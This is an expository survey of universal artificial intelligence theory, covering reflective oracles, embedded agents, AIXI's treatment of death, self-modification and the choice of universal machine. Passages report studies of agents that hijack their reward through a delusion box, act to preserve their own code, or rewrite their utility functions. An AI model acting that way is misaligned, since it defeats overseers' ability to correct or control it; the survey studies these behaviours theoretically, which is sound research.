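In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor point out that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. They supply a solution and extend reflective oracles from bits to larger sets of actions and percepts. Their class contains every strategy that a program can follow with the oracle's help. To solve the problem, the class must also contain an optimal response and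 a mixture that dominates the whole class.

For the optimal response, ties are again the difficulty, and the oracle's random answers resolve it. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions, between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big]$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may say anything. The agent acts on the answer without ever finding out that there was a tie.

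The dominant mixture is harder to construct. Weights like $2^{-K}$ can only be approached from below and add up to less than one, so the mixture's forecasts are ratios of quantities that can only be approached from below, which makes them hard to compute. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor therefore write a program that refers to its own code. At each step, it computes the numerator from below and uses the oracle to get the denominator, which is the probability the program itself assigned to the past. The program's forecasts are then computable with the oracle, and they dominate every strategy in the class.

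With both parts in place, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Players who start with such a mixture as their belief about each opponent, and who always respond optimally, come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium can require random play. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so any predictable player loses. Bayesian players have no reason to randomize on purpose, but a player who expects the opponent to play heads and tails equally often is indifferent between them, and the oracle's random answer to a tie can supply the randomness.

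That result assumes the players know the game. If they must also learn it, a grain of truth is not enough, because an optimal player may forever avoid an action it wrongly thinks is disastrous. Leike and colleagues had already shown that *Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. A Thompson sampler repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current weights, and acts for a while as though it were true. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor prove that some limit-computable Thompson samplers have strategies that come arbitrarily close to best responses in any computable game. They also use the oracle to give Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy.

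### The Reflective Universal Inductor

These results concern agents that treat their own actions as choices made from outside the model. Meulemans and colleagues pose the problem for embedded agents. They want a class of universes that contains every computable universe and every universe in which embedded Bayesian agents with beliefs about that same class act in a computable environment. The class should contain no more incomputable universes than this requires.

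Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. One adapts reflective oracles to joint distributions over actions and percepts. The other, which is new, is the *Reflective Universal Inductor*. It also uses a device that programs can query, but the queries are about one predictor rather than individual programs. Each query specifies a history, a next bit and a threshold, to find out whether the predictor gives that bit a probability above the threshold. The predictor is a universal mixture over programs that can query the device, so the device and the predictor depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent pair exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, but they don't know whether it is unique.

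| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions are about | the output of any program | the forecasts of one mixture |
| Probability lost when programs stop printing | goes to 0 or 1, as the oracle determines | stays lost |
| Priors | agents with different priors can share an oracle | all agents have the same prior |
| Questions per output bit | unlimited | a number that the program fixes beforehand |
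| Planning by agents in the class | can cover an infinite future | covers a limited number of steps, approximately |

The treatment of lost probability makes the new construction closer to Solomonoff's. Suppose a mixture consists of two equally weighted programs. One prints 1s forever, and the other prints a single 1 and then loops without printing. After the first 1, the Reflective Universal Inductor assigns probability one half to another 1 and one half to nothing following. A reflective oracle must divide the second half between 0 and 1, so the forecast for another 1 could be anything from one half to one. The division depends on the oracle and follows no principle of simplicity. The choice of oracle doesn't affect what the predictor eventually learns in a universe that keeps running.

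Before each bit of output, a program must compute, without consulting the device, how many questions it will ask. Because of this limit, an agent that always takes the exactly optimal action may not belong to the class, since working out the exact value of a plan can take infinitely many questions. An agent that approximates the values does belong, and its approximations can become more accurate and extend further into the future as time passes. In the limit, such an agent is nearly equivalent to an exactly optimal one.

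A predictor of this kind can also cope with the contrary world that defeated Solomonoff's predictor, in which each new bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. The program for that world uses the device to check whether the forecast for a 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any forecast other than exactly one half misses the true probability by more than one half. Because the program is now in the predictor's class, the convergence theorem applies and allows only finitely many errors of that size. The predictor therefore eventually learns that it cannot predict this world. From then on it forecasts exactly one half every time, and the world's bits come from the device's coin tosses.

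An agent's membership in its own hypothesis class guarantees good forecasts but not good choices. Meulemans and colleagues construct an example in which the grain of truth condition holds, yet an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. The example depends on a specially chosen reference machine. It applies to Self-AIXI and disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that the condition behind their convergence theorem fails only for exotic hypothesis classes.

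### Learning part of a pattern

Joint AIXI is better off with a reflective oracle, because an agent built on one can be among its own hypotheses and no longer has to treat its own actions as an adversary's. In August 2026, Kusum gave a short proof that the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor would learn the copying rule even if the agent's actions really were hostile.

The copying rule is only part of a hypothesis, because it predicts the rewards but not the actions. Kusum completes it by using the predictor's own forecasts wherever the rule makes no prediction, and the result is the *comparison hypothesis*. In the table, the actions are 1, 0 and 1, and the forecasts are invented.

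| Bit | Probability from the predictor | Probability from the comparison hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Action 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reward 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| All six bits | 0.0324 | 0.09 |

The two columns differ only in the rewards, so the comparison hypothesis's entire advantage comes from the reward forecasts. A program with a reflective oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, and so the comparison hypothesis too, which means that hypothesis is in the class and the predictor dominates it. The ratio between the two totals, here about 2.8, therefore has a fixed upper bound that depends on the length of the rule. If the rule and some fixed overhead take 20 bits, the ratio stays below about a million, and at most 131 reward forecasts can ever be 0.9 or lower. This holds for every sequence of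 actions, including one designed to fool the predictor.

The same argument fails at one step for Solomonoff's original mixture. The mixture's forecasts are only limit computable, so a hypothesis that copies them needn't be lower semicomputable, and the mixture isn't guaranteed to dominate it. Lattimore and colleagues used this gap to build their counterexample from the mixture's own forecasts.

Kusum's main theorem also covers rules that leave room for chance. Such a rule gives a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the probability that the next bit is 1, and both may depend on the history. Where the rule is silent, the bounds are 0 and 1. The comparison hypothesis now moves the predictor's forecast to the nearest permitted value, so if the bounds are 0.2 and 0.4, it changes a forecast of 0.7 to 0.4 and leaves a forecast of 0.3 alone. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the forecast at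 time $t$ and the permitted range. For every process $\mu$ that obeys the rule, computable or not,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \le \big(K(l,u) + C\big)\ln 2,$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the length of the rule's shortest description and $C$ is a constant. The forecasts therefore approach the permitted range with probability one. If the bracket on the right comes to 20 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most 693.

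When the two bounds coincide, the rule specifies an exact probability, and the predictor learns it. In 2011, Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalized mixture can learn such probabilities. Kusum's result shows that the reflective predictor can, but does not answer the question for the normalized mixture.

The robot that always waves is one such case. Its own waves misled it, so it kept expecting a shy robot to wave back with probability 0.8. A reflective universal predictor in the same position would learn the true probability, 0.2. The rule "the other robot waves with probability 0.2" is short and computable, and the comparison hypothesis turns it into a full hypothesis without having to explain the agent's own waves.

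Kusum derives a form of calibration from the same argument. If the predictor infinitely often gives a probability close to 0.7 that the next bit is a 1, then in the long run about 70% of those bits are 1s. This is true of every sequence, whatever produced it.

Kusum also proves a converse. Anything a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts is in the class, and there is an equally good predictor whose forecasts let a program recover every hypothesis in the class. The construction stores the hypotheses' probabilities in the forecasts for particular histories, changing at most one forecast along any sequence. It is unknown whether a program can also recover every hypothesis from the original predictor's forecasts.

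The counterexample therefore doesn't count against joint AIXI's approach of predicting actions and percepts together. The failure came from a predictor that is harder to compute than its hypotheses, and it disappears when both are at the same level of computability. The new theorem does not help ordinary joint AIXI, which still depends on the open question of which actions it would take. For the reflective version, the guarantee covers only the rewards that follow the actions it takes, regardless of who chooses them.

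## Whether the world can damage, change or outgrow the agent

AIXI learns to predict its percepts regardless of what determines its actions, even if it is a burst of radiation. But an agent can correctly predict the result of every action and still keep making the same mistake.

### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth proposes a simpler problem related to the Heating Up game, based on a suggestion by Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear site, and in some rooms the radiation can flip bits in its processor and change its actions. Let $f$ give the probability of each performed action, given the action the robot chose.

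Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot gets a reward of 0.8 per visit if it works from the doorway. Inside the room, it gets 1 if it scrubs the floor and 0 if it wanders, but the radiation switches its choice between the two with probability 0.4. Going in and choosing to scrub therefore has an expected reward of 0.6, so the robot should stay at the doorway.

AIXI goes in. Its history contains the actions the robot performed, from which it correctly learns that scrubbing earns 1 and wandering earns 0. Its planning formula assumes that it will scrub next time, so it values going in at 1. After a bad visit, it still plans to scrub on the next one. More experience doesn't change the plan, because AIXI already predicts correctly what follows each action.

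Wyeth uses the name "Hardened AIXI" for the variant that coped with magnets by reconstructing its own choices. It finds that it chose to scrub on every visit but earned a reward of 1 only six times in ten, so it learns to treat the radiation as a feature of the room.

*Self-reflective AIXI*, Wyeth's other candidate, predicts its own actions by applying the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history. Like Self-AIXI, it maximizes only over its present action. At the doorway, its self-model assigns probability 0.6 to scrubbing once inside.

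| Agent | What it learns about the room | Value of going in | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | Scrubbing earns 1 and wandering earns 0 | 1 | Goes in |
| Hardened AIXI | Choosing to scrub earns 1 six times in ten | 0.6 | Stays at the doorway |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Scrubbing earns 1, and it scrubs six times in ten | 0.6 | Stays at the doorway |

The last two agents behave differently if someone crosses the robot's wires so that "left" and "right" are always swapped. When going right is better, hardened AIXI learns to choose "left", while self-reflective AIXI keeps choosing "right" and going left. Wyeth finds self-reflective AIXI's behavior fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should tell us which action we want if we have control. The robot's owner would probably prefer hardened AIXI, because it corrects for the crossed wires.

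Wyeth gives two conditions under which self-reflective AIXI comes to value its actions correctly. First, programs with access to the reflective oracle must be able to compute the environment, the agent's policy and $f$. The process that generates the history is then among the agent's hypotheses. Second, $f$ must give every action at least some fixed positive chance of happening, whatever the agent chooses. It then follows that

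$$Q_\xi(a, h) - Q_\nu^{f \circ \pi}(a, h) \to 0.$$

The first term is the reward the agent expects if it performs action $a$ after history $h$. The second is the reward it would receive on average in the true environment $\nu$ if radiation continues to alter its policy $\pi$ according to $f$. In the limit, the agent chooses an action whose value is as close to the best as we like.

The second condition replaces deliberate exploration. To meet it, a robot at the doorway would sometimes have to stumble into the room after deciding to stay out, and would then go on learning about it. Wyeth admits to "smuggling in" this exploration and calls the examples contrived. Our robot doesn't meet the condition, because the radiation affects it only inside the room.

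An agent that never has such accidents may fail to discover its own abilities. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to cross from one island to another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent's self-model assigns a probability below 0.5 to swimming, the agent stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI jumps in and swims because it assumes that it will later act as it plans to, the same assumption that led it to enter the radioactive room.

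Catt and colleagues' convergence theorem for Self-AIXI excludes such cases with an assumption that, according to Wyeth, practically contains the conclusion. Wyeth instead tried to prove that an agent behaves almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep optimizing. That proof has a gap, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take, and Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

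Reflective oracles make the choice between a dualistic and a joint prior less important. Wyeth shows that, with these oracles, the mixture that treats policy and environment as independent and the mixture over joint histories dominate each other. A robot that starts out as a dualist can therefore learn that radiation affects its actions, and a robot with a joint prior can learn that nothing does.

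The world may also change the agent's memory, which hardened AIXI needs to reconstruct its choices. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that in some environments that modify memory, only random behaviour can be optimal. Suppose a robot must go straight at the first of two identical junctions and turn at the second, and the world erases its memory in between. A robot that follows a fixed rule takes the same action at both junctions and always fails, while one that tosses a coin at each junction succeeds one time in four.

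### When the history stops

A semimeasure can lose probability because the program behind it may stop printing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's chance of dying. The agent chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never comes, it can't act again. The chance of death after history $h$ and action $a$ is

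$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes reward behaves exactly as if death led to a state where it receives zero reward forever. Adding the same amount to every reward, which normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, can therefore change whether it avoids or seeks death. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0. They also prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death in the first case, provided some alternative has positive value. If every reward is negative, it will seek death.

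They tentatively suggest a safety device based on this result. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way.

An agent can't learn from its own death, and this distorts its estimate of the risk of dying. Suppose it considers two hypotheses about a room equally likely: the room is harmless, or each visit has a 50% chance of killing the agent. If the agent survives ten visits, the harmless hypothesis becomes 1,024 times as probable as the other, and the estimated risk of the next visit falls to about 1 in 2,000. The agent would reach the same estimate if the room were deadly and it had survived by luck. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI survives in any risky computable environment, its estimate of its chance of dying goes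 to zero along the path it takes. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

The mathematics doesn't require a stalled program to mean death. Such programs are in the mixture only because no algorithm can filter them out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the lost probability differently among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the *Choquet integral*, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

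One example has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the history stops before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. If the history stops, the agent receives nothing more on the death reading. On the ignorance reading, it receives at least 1, the lower of the two rewards, at every later step. The table compares always taking the safe action with always taking the risky action.

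| Step | Weight of the step | Expected reward, safe | Expected reward, risky (death) | Expected reward, risky (ignorance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| Weighted total over all steps | | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The safe policy is better on the death reading, and the risky one is better on the ignorance reading. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the actions pay 0 and 1, and on both readings the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3. The subtraction reverses the ranking on the death reading but not on the ignorance reading, where both values fall by exactly 1, as we would normally expect.

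The two readings always agree when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation then gives no reward. With the usual rewards between 0 and 1, we therefore can't tell from AIXI's behaviour which reading is right. Under the ignorance reading, if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. The death reading generally lacks this technical advantage when rewards can be negative.

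Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. But if the history in the example stopped because the agent had died, the ignorance reading would also be a poor guide, since it would count rewards that never come. Designers who want an agent to avoid destruction would do better to give destruction its own percept and reward than to rely on missing probability.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

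An agent with access to its own code can also change itself. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) compares four agents that plan like AIXI but pursue different goals. It first gives each agent a *delusion box*, a device that lets the agent alter its observations before receiving them.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
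| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Hypotheses that its observations rule out | Avoids constant use, because the box teaches it little about the world |

For example, suppose the reinforcement learner expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box. Ring and Orseau's formula implies that it will start using the box by the time it is about 71% sure the box exists.

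In the second stage, as in Orseau and Ring's later space-embedded model, both the agent and the environment can alter the agent's code. Ring and Orseau analyse a special case in which the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to zero. The best reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it gets full reward as long as its code survives and none while the simpleton is in its place. Ring and Orseau expect real reinforcement learners to behave similarly under reasonable circumstances, but their arguments for this are informal.

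This result depends on the simpleton receiving no reward. If the simpleton were guaranteed full reward forever, the same reinforcement learner would turn itself into one, since its formula gives no value to its code. An agent whose goal is to preserve its code would refuse the change.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also considers agents that can rewrite their goals. Suppose a cleaning robot could change its utility function so that dirty rooms count as clean. The change would rate poorly under its present utility function, because the rooms would stay dirty, but highly under the new one. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its present utility function.

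An agent may find it hard to anticipate what an equally capable successor would do. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers agents that approve a change to themselves only if they find a suitable proof. Suppose the successor also acts only on proofs in the same formal system. To trust it, the agent would like to prove that if the system proves a statement, that statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does, even though the change looks harmless. Strengthening the rules to allow such approvals may make the system inconsistent, and the agent could then approve changes that are obviously bad.

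Reflective AIXI can reason about equally powerful agents without such proofs. But it has unlimited computing power, so it can already compute everything it needs in no time and gains nothing from faster code. Wyeth and Hutter call this unlimited power a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers run the agent and environment on the same clock, so the agent's speed matters. In Hutter's framework, each machine waits while the other computes, so the agent can't tell whether a percept took a second or a billion years to produce. In the synchronous framework, the agent's last output keeps affecting the environment while the agent computes the next one. An agent adapts by finding a better action for a situation, and improves itself by finding the same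 action sooner. A robot two cycles from a staircase will fall if it takes three cycles to decide to stop. It can avoid this by rewriting its code to reach the same decision in one cycle. In Hutter's framework, both versions of the code would implement the same policy.

### Agents smaller than their world

An exact model of a world that contains the agent must include an exact model of the agent but, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent "can't fit inside its own head". A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering questions about programs that the agent would otherwise have to simulate. However, a computable world contains no such oracle, and every agent in it has limited computing power.

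Wyeth therefore worries that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power could be a "theory of nothing", in the sense that no agent in any computable world would fit it. (Hutter uses the phrase differently.) We could instead study limited agents and let their computing power grow without end, but the result might depend on how we increase it. For example, if a robot always has ten times its rival's computing power, it can simulate the rival, but if the ratio is reversed, the rival can simulate the robot. Both machines' computing power grows without limit in either case, but the robot's prospects are quite different.

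Wyeth argues in defence that some problems of embeddedness have little to do with computing limits. For example, even unlimited computing power doesn't keep AIXI out of the radioactive room. This argument doesn't cover an agent that has to decide whether a calculation is worth the effort. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address such questions, because AIXI would never need a calculator or scratch paper.

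*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) begins with a limited agent. Its worlds can run any program, and every part of such a world changes by the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. An agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of the world, with some cells for input, some for output and some for internal state. This automaton resembles Orseau and Ring's square of cells, but Lewandowski and colleagues ask when it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

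They prove that it does so if, for some number of steps $k$, the outside cells that can affect its internal state within $k$ steps are exactly its input cells. The rest of the world is then a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard problem in which an agent acts on a world whose state it can't fully see, and the automaton behaves like an ordinary policy with a memory.

In the Game of Life, the next state of a three-by-three block of cells depends on its own nine cells and the 16 cells around it, so for $k = 1$ the condition holds only if all 16 count as inputs. A glider can't reach the block without passing through them. Any damage to the block therefore arrives as an input, and even an input that destroys the agent's program is formally an observation.

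The theorem thus recovers the fixed channels of sense 1 in a world whose laws don't mention agents, but only if the boundary includes everything that can affect the agent's interior. If the cleaning robot's designers count only its camera as an input, the condition fails because radiation reaches the processor without passing through an input channel.

The block is also too small to store even one complete set of input values, because its 16 inputs can take 65,536 combinations of values and its nine cells only 512. Lewandowski and colleagues prove more generally that for any such automaton, however large, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

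They go on to define a goal for which a limited agent should never stop learning. *Interactivity* is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once we know its past:

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

Interactivity is high when the behaviour is complicated but the past helps to predict it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that if an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal stops learning, it does worse than it could have. In an experiment where agents observed only their own actions, a deep network with linear layers sustained its interactivity, and deeper versions did better, while the performance of a nonlinear network collapsed. These results concern a goal that favours constant adaptation, so they don't imply that every small agent has to keep learning. The cleaning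 robot, for example, could do well by always working from the doorway.

### Probabilities for unfinished computations

A small agent may know its world's laws but be unable to work out what they imply. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because anything that follows from a certainty must also have probability one. For example, a robot that knew the definition of π would have to be certain of π's billionth digit.

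Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, drops this requirement. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises those probabilities as it proves more statements. The theory treats the probabilities as prices for bets and requires that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited amount.

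Suppose the inductor kept pricing bets at 0.5 when each pays 1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader could keep selling these bets and pay out an average of 0.1 on each, for an average profit of 0.4 per bet with no limit on the total. To prevent this, the price must approach 0.1 long before the inductor can calculate the digits. The same requirement gives the inductor sensible probabilities for the outputs of other programs and for its own later prices.

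Logical induction therefore gives a limited reasoner a standard for good guesses about calculations it can't finish, but not an efficient way to make them. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the known algorithm is much slower than the traders it has to resist. Wyeth has a similar complaint about the best current proposals for assigning probabilities to computations, which can beat every polynomial-time rule of thumb but take exponential time. Logical induction also doesn't specify how an agent should act. An agent could use it to predict its own action, but would need another theory to evaluate the actions it expects not to take.

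## Whether the choice of universal machine brings a subject back

Solomonoff's predictor takes no actions and needs no boundary around itself, but somebody has to choose the universal machine used to measure the length of hypotheses. A hypothesis's length determines its prior weight, and a hypothesis that is short on one machine may be long on another. If the choice of machine expresses someone's opinions about the world, universal induction contains a subject even without an agent.

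### What a hundred bits can change

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice can matter. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translation program, or compiler. Suppose that machines $U$ and $V$ can simulate each other with compilers of 100 bits. Any description that works on $V$ also works on $U$ with the compiler in front of it, and the same is true in the other direction, so for every hypothesis $\nu$

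$$|K_U(\nu) - K_V(\nu)| \le 100.$$

The prior weight $2^{-K}$ of a hypothesis therefore differs between the two machines by at most a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

That factor can completely change a single forecast, but its total effect over a long sequence is modest. Each term in $U$'s mixture is at least $2^{-100}$ times the matching term in $V$'s, so $\xi_U(x) \ge 2^{-100}\,\xi_V(x)$ for every string $x$. The total surprisal of $U$'s predictor therefore exceeds that of $V$'s by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. If $V$'s predictor gave every correct symbol probability 1, $U$'s predictor could give the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times.

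However, the constant can be much larger than 100 bits. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* considers a string $s$ of a million coin tosses and a natural-looking machine, on which $s$ almost certainly has no short program. A second, rigged machine prints $s$ when it reads the one-bit program 0, and when it reads a 1 it runs the rest of its input on the natural machine. The probability of $s$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the natural machine and more than one half on the rigged one. The rigged machine can simulate the natural one with one extra bit, but the natural machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one.

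*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the effect of the choice of machine depends on whether we fix the machines or the data first. Any constant difference between two fixed machines becomes negligible compared with the length of the data as the data grow, but if the data are fixed first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. The second case applies whenever we want a forecast from the data we have now.

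Suppose the data so far are all 0s. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts a natural machine, on which "all 0s" is simpler than "some 0s, then 1s", with a "gruesome" machine on which the order is reversed. Predictors based on the two machines may disagree about the next bit. Defenders usually reply that the predictors agree in the long run, because both converge to the truth if a computable process generates the data. But nobody can run either predictor, and computable approximations of them need not converge to the same forecasts. As Sterkenburg summarizes the dilemma, a defender can't both rely on approximation to make the theory usable and rely on convergence to make the choice of machine harmless.

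### Prior knowledge, nuisance or bias

Solomonoff came to welcome this dependence. Solomonoff (2009) describes subjectivity as the amount of "personal experiential information" that a statistician has to put into the system, and calls it a desirable feature rather than a "Bug". According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) adds the practical reason that a well-chosen machine reduces the training data an agent needs, while an agent with an arbitrary machine may have to act many times before its history outweighs the choice.

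This is a good reason for a physicist to use a machine on which the equations of physics are short, but it gives no basis for choosing a machine before anyone has had any experience. Prior knowledge can also enter as data, since a predictor that has read a physics textbook will give more weight to hypotheses that agree with the book. But the predictor needs some machine to learn from the book.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This would make complexity a physical quantity, but a predictor would have to know a lot of physics to work out its prior over physical theories.

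Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call rigged machines a "philosophical nuisance" and compare them to computers with some long, arbitrary number built into the hardware, which no one would call a natural design. They tentatively count a machine as natural if it has a short compiler on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They admit that no reference machine is universally accepted, and that looking for the most natural one is circular. They would rather settle on any intuitively natural machine than wait for the best one, because natural machines should give similar complexities. They also note that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for Turing machines, and think it is easier to argue for a natural code.

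Their defence works well against a machine with a million random bits built in. It helps less in choosing between reasonable machines, since even a 1,000-bit compiler, short by a programmer's standards, allows prior weights to differ by a factor of $2^{1000}$. Rathmanner and Hutter nevertheless call the universal prior "completely objective", which seems too strong given their own discussion of machines.

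Sterkenburg is more sceptical. Sterkenburg and others have proved that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights for the hypotheses. The convergence theorems support all such choices equally, so an argument for one machine needs other grounds, and Sterkenburg thinks it will look "suspiciously like" an argument for a particular inductive bias. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is also nearly empty without a choice of machine, because every computable prediction method counts as an approximation on some universal machine.

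Every choice of universal machine involves the same assumption, which is weaker than an assumption of simplicity. Sterkenburg calls it effectiveness in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, which roughly means that a program can capture the pattern in the data. On this reading, universal induction has an objective core, but that core does not include a ranking of hypotheses by simplicity.

### An average over all machines

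Müller tried to remove the choice by letting the machines determine their own weights. If we feed random bits to a universal machine, what it has read so far may make it behave like a different universal machine from then on. The rigged machine, for example, turns into the natural one as soon as it reads a 1. The natural machine turns into the rigged one only if it happens to read about a million particular bits. Random input therefore produces a random walk from machine to machine, and we would expect the walk to spend much more time at natural machines than at rigged ones. If each machine $U$ had a long-run share $\mu(U)$ of the time, we could define the probability of a string without choosing a machine:

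$$P(s) = \sum_{U} \mu(U)\,P_U(s).$$

Müller proves that no such shares exist by constructing an endless chain of universal machines. The walk moves from each machine to the next with probability 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8 and so on. The product of these probabilities stays above 0.288, so a walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever without returning. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

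Another proof gives a deeper reason for the failure. Suppose we rename all output strings by a computable rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s. The machines still emulate each other as before, so if long-run shares existed, a string and its renamed version would be equally probable. But suitable renamings can turn any string into any of infinitely many others. Infinitely many strings can be equally probable only if each has probability zero, so every string would have probability zero.

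Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but renaming the outputs of such a set gives another that works just as well. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, whose particles can be described by listing all the positions first or all the velocities first. Neither order is the true one, and Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on a machine must fail for this reason. The proof covers only the random walk. The wider conclusion assumes that no way of naming things is better than the others, which Rathmanner and Hutter might deny, since they hope to find a natural code.

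Choosing weights for the machines by hand doesn't help much either. If the weights are computable, the average over machines is another universal mixture, which we could have obtained by choosing a single machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies such mixtures and concludes that any class of machines with special advantages for induction must restrict how its members weight one another.

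In his later theory of observer states, Müller accepts the dependence on the machine and predicts only what holds on every machine. McQueen and Müller point out that theorems in algorithmic information theory normally have this form. For example, as a run of 1s grows, the probability of another 1 approaches one on every machine. But the probability after exactly ten 1s depends on the machine, so the theory makes no numerical prediction about it.

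### Why an agent can keep a bad prior

A predictor with a bad prior receives corrective data regardless of what it predicts, but an agent's data depend on its actions, and a bad prior can discourage the actions that would reveal the mistake. Leike and Hutter construct an extreme example, the *dogmatic prior*.

Take any computable policy $\pi$ and AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$. The construction adds an environment $\nu_\pi$, which produces the same percepts as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever. The new mixture is

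$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because it gives every environment on AIXI's list some positive weight.

Suppose a robot can stay at its charging station, where it earns an average reward of 0.1, or go into the next room, where it would earn 1. The dogma is "stay at the station", and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

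| | Environment that punishes leaving | Ordinary mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the weight at the start | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Share after a million steps at the station | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Value of staying | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of leaving | 0 | at most 1 |

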